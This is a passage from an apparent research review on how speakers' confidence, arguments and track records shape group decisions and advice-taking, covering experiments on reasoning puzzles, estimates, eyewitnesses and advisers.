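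However, a link between confidence and correctness could produce the same result even if partners ignored confidence. Suppose that two people disagree about a sum, and the one who is right always wins because she can show her working. If she is also the more confident in 80% of such disagreements, the more confident person will win 80% of them. Suppose also that people do defer to confidence on matters of opinion, where the more confident person wins 65% of disagreements. In this example confidence sways people only on matters of opinion, but comparing the two percentages would suggest that it sways them more in arithmetic.

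Zarnoth and Sniezek's analysis suggests that much of the difference between tasks arose this way. According to Wesson, they concluded that confidence itself had a fairly constant influence across types of task, while being right added the most influence on intellective tasks. Confidence still had an effect of its own on the mathematics problems, which suggests that proof did not settle every disagreement. If it had, a member who was right would always have prevailed over a confident partner who was wrong.

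A third explanation is that many people could not follow the proofs. Of the three types of question in the table, difficult mathematics had the highest rate of agreement with the most confident member. A partner who cannot follow the algebra has to rely on someone else's answer, whereas almost everyone can form an opinion. Wesson argues that the type of task may therefore matter less than a person's ability to do it. Across nine experiments on verbal expressions of confidence, she found that people relied more on a speaker's confidence when they were less confident themselves. Her participants read statements without discussing them, so the experiments cannot show how a group would handle a difficult proof.

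Wesson also objects to how Zarnoth and Sniezek grouped their six types of question into two categories. The figures for analogies, which they classed as intellective, are much closer to those for opinions than to those for difficult mathematics. Levine and Smith report that on some types of question, including analogies, a correct answer usually needs two supporters to win. The mathematics problems alone may therefore account for much of the contrast between intellective and judgmental tasks.

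The overlap between confidence and correctness has the most direct support of these explanations, which comes from Zarnoth and Sniezek's own analysis. It explains why confidence seemed to matter more on provable questions, but not why confident people who were wrong could still prevail on them. The other members' ability to follow and use a proof seems more important in explaining those cases.

### Correct members who keep quiet

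A proof can persuade a group only if someone presents it. In *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, Aramovich and Larson (2013) studied when members who have the right answer show the others how to reach it. They assumed that groups want to be right but also want to finish quickly, so a correct majority can just adopt its answer, whereas a correct minority has to explain itself. In two studies, one asking people what they would do and the other observing groups at work, correct minorities were more likely than correct majorities to demonstrate the solution. Groups with a goal that encouraged members to learn also gave more demonstrations.

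Trouche and colleagues report that in Aramovich and Larson's data, people with correct answers tended to be more confident, but confidence was "clearly the more important variable" during discussion. Confidence affected which solutions members preferred, whether or not those solutions were correct. One reason was that a member who alone had the right answer tended not to express it if she was unsure of it.

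Keeping a correct answer to oneself out of self-doubt differs from the confidence heuristic, although the group may end up with the same answer. Suppose a woman works out that the ball costs 5 cents, hears four colleagues say 10 cents, and says nothing because she decides she must have made a mistake. Her colleagues never hear her proof, which they might have accepted at once, and they never compare her confidence with their own. Telling them to give less weight to confidence would not help, but asking everyone for an answer before the discussion might.

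People can also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to confidence. Niccum (2022), a news report on a study of demonstrability in organisational teams, quotes the business researcher Nate Meikle on people's conflicting motives, such as wanting the right answer but also wanting to please the boss.

People who guess correctly can also distort the results of multiple-choice tests, because they have no proof to offer. If a confident group member persuades one of them to change her answer, the researchers will record a case in which confidence outweighed correctness. Aramovich and Larson raised this problem themselves and suggested letting people write their own answers, which makes a lucky guess much less likely.

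### Arguments without a confident speaker

Trouche and colleagues took up that suggestion in the first of four experiments designed to separate arguments from confidence. They gave 42 students in Paris the bat-and-ball problem and two similar problems, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. After answering a problem and explaining the answer aloud, each student read a short printed argument, presented as one that another participant had given the week before. The arguments came from earlier participants, but the researchers had edited them lightly and matched those for the right and wrong answers in length and structure. None contained phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess", and because the arguments were printed, students could not hear a tone of voice.

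Students who had given a wrong answer read an argument for the right one on 40 occasions, and they switched on 18 of them. Students who had the right answer read an argument for the wrong one on 35 occasions and never switched. A valid argument can therefore change people's minds without a confident speaker.

The second experiment tested whether people's confidence in their own answers made them harder to persuade. Trouche and colleagues recruited 215 people online and gave them this puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people say there is no way to tell, because they do not know whether Linda is married. The correct answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

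The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the person also justified it correctly. All 19 people who met this standard kept their answer after reading an argument against it. Of the 166 who gave the usual wrong answer for the usual reason, 65 changed their minds after reading the correct argument, and 62 of those could then explain the solution. The more confident half changed their minds slightly more often than the less confident half (42% compared with 36%), though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. It is surprising that the more confident people were no less willing to change their minds, because more than a third of the people who were wrong had chosen the top of a nine-point scale, meaning they were as sure of their answer as of the things they were most sure about.

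Further tests made it unlikely that the correct argument worked only because it sounded clever. Trouche and colleagues changed the puzzle to ask whether a married person was looking at another married person. The correct answer to this version is that no one can tell, so the original argument is invalid. It persuaded only one of 26 people, compared with 21 of 50 in a similar test of the original puzzle. They also replaced the arguments they had chosen with ones picked at random from those participants had written. These worked at least as well, and 41 of the 83 people who had given the usual wrong answer switched.

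The results with printed arguments show that a speaker's confidence is not necessary for persuasion on these problems. They do not rule out an effect of confidence, because the researchers removed it and did not vary it. An invalid argument from someone who sounded completely certain might have persuaded a few of the people who were right. In the first experiment, people kept their wrong answer on 22 of 40 occasions after reading a valid argument for the right one. A single printed paragraph is a weak form of demonstration, because the reader cannot ask questions or object.

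### The same puzzle in face-to-face groups

In the third experiment, people could argue with one another. Trouche and colleagues gave the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick to 98 university students in Switzerland, who first answered alone, rated their confidence and wrote down their reasons. The students then discussed the puzzle in groups of three to five until they agreed on an answer. The researchers analysed 22 of the 25 groups. Only 22% of the students in these groups had solved the puzzle alone, but 14 of the 22 groups solved it.

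Eleven groups contained at least one student who had solved the puzzle alone, and all 11 adopted the correct answer. In five of them, a single student persuaded others who had all started with the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, the student with the right answer was not the most confident member, so following the most confident person would have led these groups to a wrong answer. Three other groups reached the right answer even though every member had first said that no one could tell.

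One of the excluded groups did not adopt the correct answer, although one of its members had found it alone. The members understood the logic but objected that "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone, since widowers and people in civil unions may fit neither description. Trouche and colleagues left the group out because they considered this answer defensible. That decision is reasonable, but it removed the only exception, and with the group included, the correct answer would have prevailed in 11 of 12 groups. The objection fits Laughlin and Ellis's analysis quite well, because a proof requires an agreed system of concepts, and these students did not accept the one the puzzle relies on.

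The more serious limitation is that confidence and correctness conflicted directly in only four groups, and four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%. The students also rated their confidence before the discussion, and nobody measured how confident they sounded during it. A student who was hesitant on paper may well have sounded certain after explaining both possibilities to her friends. The experiments with printed arguments avoid this problem because the arguments had no speaker, so the two kinds of experiment together make a stronger case than either alone.

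It is also unclear how many students understood the solution they accepted. Afterwards, each student worked alone on two new puzzles. One had the same structure as the original, and the right answer to the other was that no one could tell. Of the 55 students whose groups had found the right answer, 31 solved both. The other 24 may have understood the original puzzle without being able to apply the idea elsewhere, or they may have just gone along with the group. A group can thus follow the truth-wins pattern even if the proof does not convince every member.

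### When a valid proof does not persuade

Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which arguments were most likely to decide the outcome. They point out that if confidence had prevailed on these problems, this would have implied that it mattered at least as much on less clear-cut ones, but that the success of arguments here doesn't show they would also prevail there. Their fourth experiment shows how quickly the result can weaken even in simple arithmetic.

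They gave three problems to 151 French children aged about 10 or 11, who answered alone and then discussed two of the problems in groups of four or five. One problem asked how long four birds would take to circle a mountain if three birds took 30 minutes. Another asked how many books were on a shelf if one book was 33rd from the left and 44th from the right. The third asked for a stamp collector's total profit if he bought a stamp for €60, sold it for €70, bought it back for €80 and sold it for €90. Some children received equivalent versions with different stories. The table compares their results with those of the Swiss students. As before, the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it came with a proper justification.

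| Problem | Right when alone | Groups with a correct member | Adopted the correct answer | Correct member not the most confident | Adopted the correct answer in these cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul, Linda and Patrick (students) | 22% | 11 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Birds and books (children) | 7% and 13% | 15 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Stamp collector (children) | 25% | 13 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

More children solved the stamp problem alone than either of the other two problems, but those who solved it had the most trouble persuading their groups, so its answer was harder to demonstrate. Confidence also influenced groups more on this problem. In four groups, the children with the right answer were less confident on average than those who disagreed with them, and only one of these groups adopted the right answer. On the other two problems, groups adopted the right answer in nine of ten such cases.

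The numbers are again small, and the difference between 14 of 15 and 8 of 13 falls just short of statistical significance. But an older experiment with adults had a similar result. Johnson and Torcivia (1967), in *Group and individual performance on a single-stage task*, gave pairs the original version of the problem, in which a man trades a horse. According to Trouche and colleagues, the more confident partner often prevailed even when wrong. Maier and Solem found in 1952 that people with the right answer had little influence when they were in the minority and the group had no leader.

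This is puzzling, because a proof takes only two lines. The collector paid 60 + 80 = €140 and received 70 + 90 = €160, so he made €20. However, there is also an argument for the usual wrong answer, €10, which is that he gained €10 on the first sale, lost €10 when he bought the stamp back for more than he had sold it for, and gained €10 on the second sale. This argument double-counts the cost of buying the stamp back. The second gain of €10 is already the difference between the €80 he paid and the €90 he received, so there is no separate loss to subtract.

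A child who adds up the payments has a valid proof but may be unable to answer someone who asks about the €10 loss. Trouche and colleagues suggest that this is why correct children struggled to contradict confident ones, though they did not test the idea. The correct answer to the bat-and-ball problem is easier to defend, because the question gives a total that rules out the wrong answer of 10 cents. The stamp problem has no such check on €10, so a group can be left with two calculations that both look sound.

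In other cases the listeners lack the concepts that a proof requires. Levin and Druyan (1993) found that confident schoolchildren could persuade their classmates of wrong answers to a physics problem. Trouche and colleagues point out that the problem required 13-year-olds to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed, or how fast something turns, which they had probably never studied. The wrong answer may have had the more sensible argument behind it, so the experiment cannot separate the influence of the children's confidence from that of their arguments.

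Confidence therefore seems to lose most of its influence when members can produce, hear and follow a proof that also addresses the mistake they are making. On the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick and the problems about birds and books, correct members who were not the most confident prevailed in 15 of 16 cases. Where a proof was possible only in principle, because the correct member kept quiet or could not answer a plausible objection, confident but wrong members often prevailed, much as they can on questions that have no proof. Researchers classify both kinds of problem as intellective, so an average over intellective tasks depends heavily on which problems they choose. This may explain much of the disagreement between Zarnoth and Sniezek's results and those of Trouche and colleagues.

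A small change in wording can sometimes move a problem from one kind to the other. Trouche and colleagues cite a study by Sander and Mathieu (2005) in which 46% of undergraduates gave the usual wrong answer to a trading problem when the trader bought and sold the same object twice. Only 12% did when the trader dealt in two different objects at the same prices, since nothing looked like a loss between the two sales. A child who knows that the collector made €20 might do better to ask her group to imagine two different stamps than to repeat her calculation more firmly.

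## Group experiments on questions that no member can prove

Estimates and perceptual judgments cannot be proved correct, whereas even the stamp problem has a proof. Whether confidence helps a group with these judgments depends on who is confident. Researchers have studied this both by controlling who had the better evidence and by leaving it to chance.

### Partners with unequal evidence

Pulford and colleagues ran three experiments with paid students to test whether better-informed people are more confident and therefore more persuasive. In the first, 28 pairs imagined that two witnesses had each helped to create a likeness of a criminal. Each partner saw only one of the likenesses, but both saw the same nine photographs of suspects. On most trials, one partner's likeness closely resembled one of the nine faces and the other's resembled none of them. The partners took turns at having the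 better evidence. On a few trials, both likenesses were good or both were poor, which made the pattern harder to notice.

The partners could talk for up to two minutes before each wrote down a choice. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they chose different faces. The friends choosing a restaurant would rank their outcomes in the same order.

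The other two experiments used shapes instead of faces, in the kind of task that Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman later used to study deception. One partner's target was close in size to one of the two shapes, and the other partner's target was midway between them. Neither knew that their targets differed. In the last experiment, some pairs talked face to face and others typed messages from separate rooms.

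| Experiment | Pairs | Partner with strong evidence prevailed | Partner with weak evidence prevailed | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, talking | 28 | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| Shapes, talking | 41 | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Shapes, talking or typing | 39 | 85% | 10% | 6% |

The researchers did not ask for answers before the discussion, because stating an answer might have made people harder to persuade. They counted agreement on the right option as a success for the partner with strong evidence, and agreement on any other option as a success for the partner with weak evidence. This probably understates the influence of strong evidence in the first experiment. In a pilot study, people working alone with a good likeness chose the right face only 73% of the time, so when a pair agreed on a wrong face, the partner with strong evidence may well have proposed it.

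The effect of discussion on each partner can be estimated by comparison with the pilot study. People with a poor likeness chose the right face 7% of the time alone and 60% of the time after a discussion, while those with a good likeness fell from 73% to 66%. These comparisons are approximate because different people took part in the pilot, but the less-informed partner clearly gained much more than the other lost.

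Confidence was informative in these experiments because the researchers used pilot studies to choose materials that made people with strong evidence both accurate and confident. In the pilot for the first experiment, people who chose the right face from a good likeness were 71% confident on average, while those who chose a wrong face from a poor likeness were 38% confident. For the shapes, the corresponding figures were 88% and 76%. The results therefore show that pairs can make good use of confidence when it is informative, but not how often it is informative in ordinary life. Koriat's consensually wrong items, on which the more confident person is usually mistaken, would have been a much harder test.

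Pulford and colleagues also did not vary confidence separately from evidence. A participant with a good likeness could point out that the ears were long and the hair matched the third photograph, which gave the partner a reason as well as an impression of certainty. The shapes offered much less to describe, and some conversations consisted of little more than one partner suggesting an answer and the other repeating it. These conversations are better evidence that confidence itself was persuasive.

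Because partners with strong evidence prevailed more often with shapes than with faces, Pulford and colleagues conclude that people rely more on confidence when they cannot easily put their reasons into words. The comparison only weakly supports this. People chose among nine faces but only two shapes, and the strong evidence was stronger for shapes, since people who had it chose correctly 90.5% of the time alone. People with weak evidence about the shapes were right 53% of the time by guessing, so talking improved their accuracy by at most 39 percentage points, compared with 53 points for faces. By this measure, better-informed partners had more influence with faces, which gave people more to talk about.

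### The first answer suggested

Pulford and colleagues expected pairs to do better face to face, where they could see expressions and hear tone of voice, but found no reliable difference between talking and typing. A study of 39 pairs could easily miss a small difference. Even when pairs could only type, the partner with strong evidence prevailed on most trials.

Suggesting an answer first is a cue that works in both settings. Partners with strong evidence did so on 73% of trials, so suggesting first was a fairly good sign of knowledge. People who more often suggested an answer first also prevailed more often, with a correlation of about 0.4 whether their evidence was strong or weak. Speaking first without suggesting an answer, often by asking what the other person thought, was not reliably linked to prevailing.

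The cue can therefore also help someone who answers quickly on poor evidence. In the last experiment, partners with weak evidence made the first suggestion on 27% of trials. Partners who were more dominant and less open to new experience prevailed more often when their evidence was weak, but no personality trait reliably predicted who prevailed with strong evidence. In the experiment with faces, the better-informed partner seemed less persuasive when the likely gap in confidence between the two was below about 25 points, but the researchers present this only as a possible trend.

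Moving first seems to have a similar effect when people communicate by touch. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (2019) describes pairs who signalled confidence through the speed and force of their movements while looking for an odd item in a visual display. The person who moved first determined the pair's choice about two-thirds of the time. Pairs with similar sensitivity did better together than their better member did alone. Pairs in which the weaker member had less than 40% of the stronger's sensitivity did worse than the stronger member alone. This fits the model by Bahrami and colleagues, though there were only five such pairs.

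### Discussions of numerical estimates

Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) ran experiments covering 969 face-to-face discussions by 211 teams, without controlling who had the better evidence. Participants estimated numbers such as distances, historical dates and stock prices. Silver and Mellers described the procedure in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine. Participants gave up their phones, entered their own estimates and rated their confidence. They then talked in small groups for two or three minutes and entered new estimates, but the groups did not have to agree. The researchers compared the average estimates before and after the discussion.

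The average improved only about 55% to 60% of the time. To predict when it would, Silver and colleagues calculated how closely confidence followed accuracy among each group's members before anyone spoke. A group scored high if members with better estimates were more confident than members with worse ones, and low if they were less confident.

They call this measure collective confidence calibration, but it is closer to discrimination. A group in which everyone is far too confident can still get a perfect score if the more accurate members are always more confident than the less accurate ones. The measure has much the same role as *q* in the formula for pairs.

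Groups with higher scores were more likely to improve their average by talking. The score was a strong predictor even after the researchers controlled for how much the group knew beforehand. Silver and colleagues explain this by saying that members move towards the most confident person's estimate, whether it is good or bad.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers only measured how well confidence matched accuracy and did not control it. As with Zarnoth and Sniezek's results, a group that seems to follow its most confident member may instead be persuaded by that member's argument.

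People's own accounts of such discussions support this alternative. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, describes an experiment in which members of a live audience estimated quantities alone, then discussed each one for about a minute in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual answers. People who discussed estimates of this kind reported sharing arguments, not just following the most confident person. But they may not know what persuaded them, and a confident speaker's argument may seem better than it is.

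### Better members and a worse average

A discussion can make most people's estimates more accurate while making their average less accurate. Suppose four people guess that a jar of 640 beans holds 500, 600, 700 and 840. The average of their guesses is 660, only 20 too high, because the low guesses nearly cancel out the high ones. But the individual guesses are off by 110 beans on average.

Suppose the person who guessed 700 is the most confident, and each of the others moves halfway towards her. The guesses become 600, 650, 700 and 770. Their average is 680, which is 40 too high and twice as far off as before. But the individual guesses are now only 60 beans from the truth on average, and none is further away than before.

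Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, show that this follows from a general relation. If error is the squared distance from the truth and the spread of opinion is the variance of the estimates, then

change in members' average error = change in the error of the group's average + change in the spread of opinion

In the bean example, the error of the average estimate rises by 1,200 and the spread of the estimates falls by 11,850, so the members' average error falls by 10,650. When discussion brings estimates closer together, the members' average error must fall by more than the error of the average estimate, or rise by less.

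Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed six earlier sets of experiments, including those by Silver and colleagues. The spread of estimates fell in 90% of 2,236 trials, each with one group answering one question. In open discussions, people who changed their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when the group's average got worse. The most accurate people also tended to improve, and the researchers found no sign that they improved less than others.

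In Silver and colleagues' experiments, the groups' average confidence rose about 90% of the time, but their average estimate improved only 55% to 60% of the time. At least 30% of discussions must therefore have increased confidence without improving the average, which Silver and colleagues call the illusion of effective discussion. But participants also said that talking had improved their own answers, and Pilgrim and Becker's analysis suggests that this belief was correct more often than the group averages imply. The illusion matters more for a manager who asks a team for one figure and takes the team's increased confidence as a sign that the figure is better than the average of its members' first guesses.

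According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Sniezek and Henry (1989) found that groups tended to be both more accurate and more confident than individuals, so some of the extra confidence in such groups may be justified. However, a typical individual is easier to beat than the average of several people's first estimates, the standard Silver and colleagues used. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* also describes later work by Blanchard and colleagues, in which working together increased errors more for overconfident pairs than for underconfident or well-calibrated ones.

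A group can also rely too heavily on its most accurate member. In the bean example, the best individual guess was 600, 40 beans from the truth, while the average of the first guesses was only 20 away. If the person who guessed 600 had also been the most confident and everyone had adopted her answer, the average would have moved further from the truth. Pilgrim and Becker's model predicts this overshoot when a few accurate people have very strong influence. They could not test that part of the model because the experiments did not record how much influence each person had.

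### Partners who match each other's confidence

Silver and colleagues measured confidence before anyone spoke, but people who work together soon adjust how confident they say they are. Bang and colleagues (2017) studied this habit, which they called confidence matching. *How Trait Confidence and Communication Shape Dyadic Decision Outcomes and Confidence Matching* describes their experiment, in which partners answered separately and then saw each other's answers and confidence ratings. A computer took the more confident answer as the pair's decision. Over repeated trials, partners' ratings became more alike than those of people working alone, especially when the partners learned whether they had been right.

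Matching was most useful when the partners had similar ability. Suppose two people are each right 85% of the time on the half of the questions they feel surer about, and 55% of the time on the other half. The first rates their confidence at 95% on the surer half and 80% on the other, while the second gives 75% and 55%. If the pair goes with the higher rating, it always follows the first person, whose lowest rating is above the second's highest, and is right 70% of the time. If both learn to use the same two ratings, and toss a coin when their ratings are equal, the pair is right 77.5% of the time.

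When partners differ in ability, matching their confidence can remove useful information. Suppose that the stronger partner is right on 95% of the questions she is surer about and 65% of the others, while the weaker partner's figures are 70% and 50%. If each reports these figures honestly, following the more confident person makes the pair right 81% of the time. If both instead say "80%" when they are surer and "60%" when they are less sure, the pair's accuracy falls to 76%, which is below the 80% that the stronger partner would achieve alone. Accuracy falls because the weaker partner's "80%" now has as much influence as the stronger one's, even though neither intends to mislead the other.

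In Bang and colleagues' experiment, the gains were smaller when partners differed in ability. Their earlier experiment, *Does interaction matter?*, had shown a similar pattern. The researchers rescaled the partners' confidence ratings, much as Koriat did, and a computer then chose the more confident answer. Rescaling helped slightly when the weaker partner had more than about 60% of the stronger partner's sensitivity and hurt slightly below that level.

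Partners in the 2017 experiment had a reason to match each other's confidence, because the computer followed the higher rating. But *How Trait Confidence and Communication Shape Dyadic Decision Outcomes and Confidence Matching* reports that Pescetelli and Yeung saw matching almost immediately in a task with no joint decisions. In the paper's own experiment, partners also matched when they talked, but matching predicted improvements in accuracy only for those who saw each other's ratings without talking. People who can question each other may learn who is right in other ways.

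People who match a partner's confidence sometimes change only the confidence they report. *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* describes two experiments that used requests for more information as a sign of how sure participants privately felt. When participants received no feedback, they matched their partner's confidence ratings and also changed how much information they sought, which suggests that their private confidence had changed. When they had feedback and a rule for making joint decisions, they matched the ratings but sought as much information as before. An observer could not tell from matching ratings alone whether private confidence had changed.

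When partners match each other's confidence, the less confident one tends to gain more confidence than the other loses, according to earlier work cited in *How Trait Confidence and Communication Shape Dyadic Decision Outcomes and Confidence Matching*. This may partly explain why pairs often become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Finding the most accurate member

A group need not rely on confidence if its members can tell in some other way who is likely to be right. Littlepage and colleagues found that members could often identify the most accurate person even when nobody could demonstrate a solution. Bonner and Bolinger (2013) were more concerned that groups mistake the confident for the correct, and in *Separating the confident from the correct* they looked for ways to make groups draw on what their members know. Their concern is compatible with Littlepage and colleagues'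 finding, because a group may recognise expertise well on some questions and be easily misled on others. Silver and colleagues also asked participants who knew most in their group, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that groups that answered correctly were more likely to benefit from discussion.

Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, describes a study by Sniezek that gives some idea of how much this ability improves forecasts. Sniezek compared several ways of reaching a joint forecast with a simple average of individual forecasts. Error was 7.5% lower than that of the average when a group chose one member to decide for everyone, 2.3% lower when it used the Delphi method, in which members revise their estimates over several rounds without meeting, and only 0.8% lower when it reached a consensus. The best members' own forecasts had an error 11.6% lower than the average.

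Groups that chose one person to decide achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that their best members did. They probably could not have achieved all of it, because the person with the best forecast on a given occasion may have been partly lucky. But they clearly chose better than at random, and a group that chooses well has little to gain from negotiating a consensus that weakens the chosen person's influence.

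*Group Discussions Improve Competence Calibration* reports that people usually rate their own competence so inaccurately that giving more weight to those who rate themselves highly produces worse estimates than a simple average. When people discussed unrelated judgment problems beforehand, their ratings matched their accuracy better, and the weighted estimates became more accurate. People may learn about their own ability from hearing how others approach similar questions, even if nobody tells them the answers.

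Mellers suggested three simpler measures in the interview with Knowledge at Wharton. Members could think of a reason why they might be wrong, hear everyone's estimate and reasons, and change their estimates only if they trusted the reasons they heard. She and Silver had not yet tested these measures. The last two could reduce the advantage of speaking first or sounding sure, but they would help less on questions where the most common reasons are misleading.

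Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, describe a method that can help with such questions. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will agree. The group then favours the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose seven people say Australia's capital is Sydney and three say Canberra. The seven expect 10% of the group to say Canberra, while the three, who know that Sydney is a common mistake, expect 20%. The average prediction is 13%, but 30% actually say Canberra, so the group chooses it. Bang and Frith report that this method produces better decisions than either majority voting or weighting votes by confidence. The method works in this example because people who know the right answer also know that others will get it wrong, which their confidence alone does not show.

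When no member can prove an answer, how often confidence helps depends mainly on which members are confident. In Pulford and colleagues' experiments with shapes, when one partner had clearly better evidence and reason to share it honestly, that partner prevailed about nine times as often as the other. Groups answering ordinary estimation questions improved on the average of their members' initial estimates only slightly more than half the time, and were less likely to do so when their most confident members had the worst estimates. These groups also faced a stricter test, because following a confident member helps only if it brings the group closer to the truth than that average, whereas a confident partner helps a pair if she is more accurate than the person she persuades.

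## Experiments with human advisers, and whether being found wrong costs them influence

In a discussion, the most confident member may also have the best evidence, speak first and give reasons, so it is hard to tell which of these persuades the others. Researchers who study advice use a simpler arrangement, the judge-adviser design, which *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes as the usual method in this field. One person, the judge, makes an initial judgment alone, receives advice and then makes a final decision. The adviser has no vote, and the judge and adviser don't have to agree.

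Comparing the judge's first and revised answers shows how far the advice moved her. If she guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, hears an adviser say 170 and changes her estimate to 165, she has moved three-quarters of the way to the adviser's figure, so the advice has a weight of 0.75.

Researchers can also script what the adviser says. They can send the same estimate to two sets of judges, label it "95% confident" for one and "30% confident" for the other, and attribute any difference in how far the judges move toward it to the stated confidence. They can also control how often the adviser is wrong. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that real advisers' confidence and accuracy often go together. A judge who follows a confident real adviser may therefore be choosing sensibly. The drawback of scripting is that judges cannot ask the adviser for reasons.

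### Two advisers who were right equally often

According to Pulford and colleagues, Price and Stone (2004) used the term "confidence heuristic" in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* without knowing that Thomas and McFadyen had already defined it. Price and Stone had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who estimated the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. The advisers always agreed on the direction and were both right about 18 stocks, but one was about 15 percentage points more confident. For example, when the moderate adviser said 65%, the other said 80%. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident.

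Two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a pre-publication announcement of the results. They also thought he knew more, and in the last of three experiments his confidence led them to overestimate how many stocks he had called correctly. The students had seen both advisers' records, so they did not favor him simply because they lacked evidence of his accuracy.

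The students may, however, have been scoring the advisers in a way that favours extreme predictions. Suppose the moderate adviser had said 75% every time and the overconfident one 90%. The overconfident adviser would have been closer to the outcome on the 18 stocks that both called correctly and further from it on the other six. Those six misses would have been large enough to make his Brier score worse, at 0.210 against 0.188, but a student who compared the advisers one stock at a time would have rated him the better adviser on 18 of the 24. Sah and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that the students had little reason to study the records closely, since they made no predictions of their own and apparently had no money at stake.

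Not everyone prefers the more confident adviser. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This is somewhat at odds with Price and Stone's last experiment, which suggested that people who enjoy thinking had a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser, though enjoying thought and reflecting on a particular forecast may be different traits. Advisers in the newer experiments also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if it was lower on average. Varying confidence is a sensible cue to expertise, but an adviser could also vary it at random.

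### Questions of fact and questions of taste

Van Swol and Sniezek (2005) studied real advisers and compared five factors that might affect whether a judge adopts an adviser's answer: the adviser's confidence, the adviser's accuracy, the judge's trust in the adviser, whether the two already knew each other, and whether the judge could set the adviser's pay. Pulford and colleagues report that only confidence predicted use of the advice. Judges who trusted their advisers more followed them more often, but trust did not reliably improve the prediction once the analysis included confidence. The advisers were not scripted, so their confidence may have reflected other things that impressed the judges, such as a good explanation.

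Pulford and colleagues class this task as intellective, even though they expect confidence to have the most influence on judgmental tasks. Van Swol (2011), in *Forecasting another's enjoyment versus giving the right answer*, compared the two types. An adviser's confidence was a more important predictor on questions with a correct answer. When the task was to forecast someone's tastes, judges were more influenced by whether they trusted the adviser and thought the adviser shared their values. Van Swol videotaped the conversations in her second experiment. Advisers offered more information with their taste forecasts, and offering information made judges more likely to accept the advice only on those forecasts.

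This effect is in the same direction as the one Zarnoth and Sniezek found in groups, and it again counts against the claim that confidence matters most where proof is unavailable. However, an adviser may be unable to prove a correct answer to a factual question, as with the capital of Australia. Wesson's intellective task, for example, used general-knowledge questions. On such questions the listener can only judge whether the adviser seems to know. On a question of taste, she can ask whether the adviser shares her tastes, which is probably more useful than how strongly he holds them. Confidence may therefore matter most on factual questions that the listener cannot check. Many researchers call these tasks intellective, but they are judgmental by the definition used here.

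Wesson also asked about matters of opinion, and found that the type of question affected how much a speaker's confidence influenced people's choices. The difficulty of the question and the timing of the advice also mattered, which fits her finding that people rely more on a speaker's confidence when they are unsure. Her participants thought more confident speakers were more competent, but liked them less if they were too confident. Information about the speakers' past performance considerably changed both perceptions and choices, though confidence still had some influence.

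### Witnesses caught in an error

A confident adviser can lose credibility quickly if a mistake comes to light. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues tested this with mock trials in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), as Jarrett describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). Forty-eight students read one of four versions of a transcript about a theft on a campus. The main witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain, and in half the versions the witness wrongly put the thief's departure from the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim did. Students found the confident witness more credible when there was no error, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one. An uncertain witness who made the mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made none.

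In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first they believed the confident one. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and found the uncertain one more credible. Nobody could check what had happened in the accident, and the participants decided whom to believe about it based on the witnesses' errors on a separate question that could be checked.

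MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue from two further experiments with opposing witnesses that people treat confidence as a valid sign of accuracy until they have evidence of how a particular person's confidence relates to their accuracy. After that, they give more credit to witnesses whose confidence was justified. This account and the confidence heuristic make the same prediction about a stranger whose record is unknown, so experiments can distinguish the two only by revealing how often the stranger is right.

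### What listeners do with an adviser's record

Sah and colleagues varied an adviser's confidence and accuracy, and measured how much participants changed their estimates and what they thought of the adviser. In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with prizes for accuracy. Each participant had one fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen full-body photographs. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong by 20 to 40 pounds every time, and expressed an average confidence of either 95% or 30%. Participants learned the true weight after each estimate. For the next five photographs, the advice was always right but came without a confidence rating, and participants received no feedback.

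Participants' credibility ratings followed the pattern in the mock trials. Advisers who had been right scored 4.00 if they had been confident and 3.67 if they had been unsure. Those who had been wrong scored 2.84 if they had been unsure and 2.23 if they had been confident.

When participants used the later advice, however, they moved 84% of the way towards advisers who had been right and 54% of the way towards those who had been wrong, and the advisers' earlier confidence made no reliable difference. Confident advisers who had been wrong five times in a row had damaged their reputations more than unsure ones had, but there was no clear sign that they had lost more influence. Both kept a lot of influence. Participants may have reasoned that someone who had seen the whole body was worth listening to even after some large errors.

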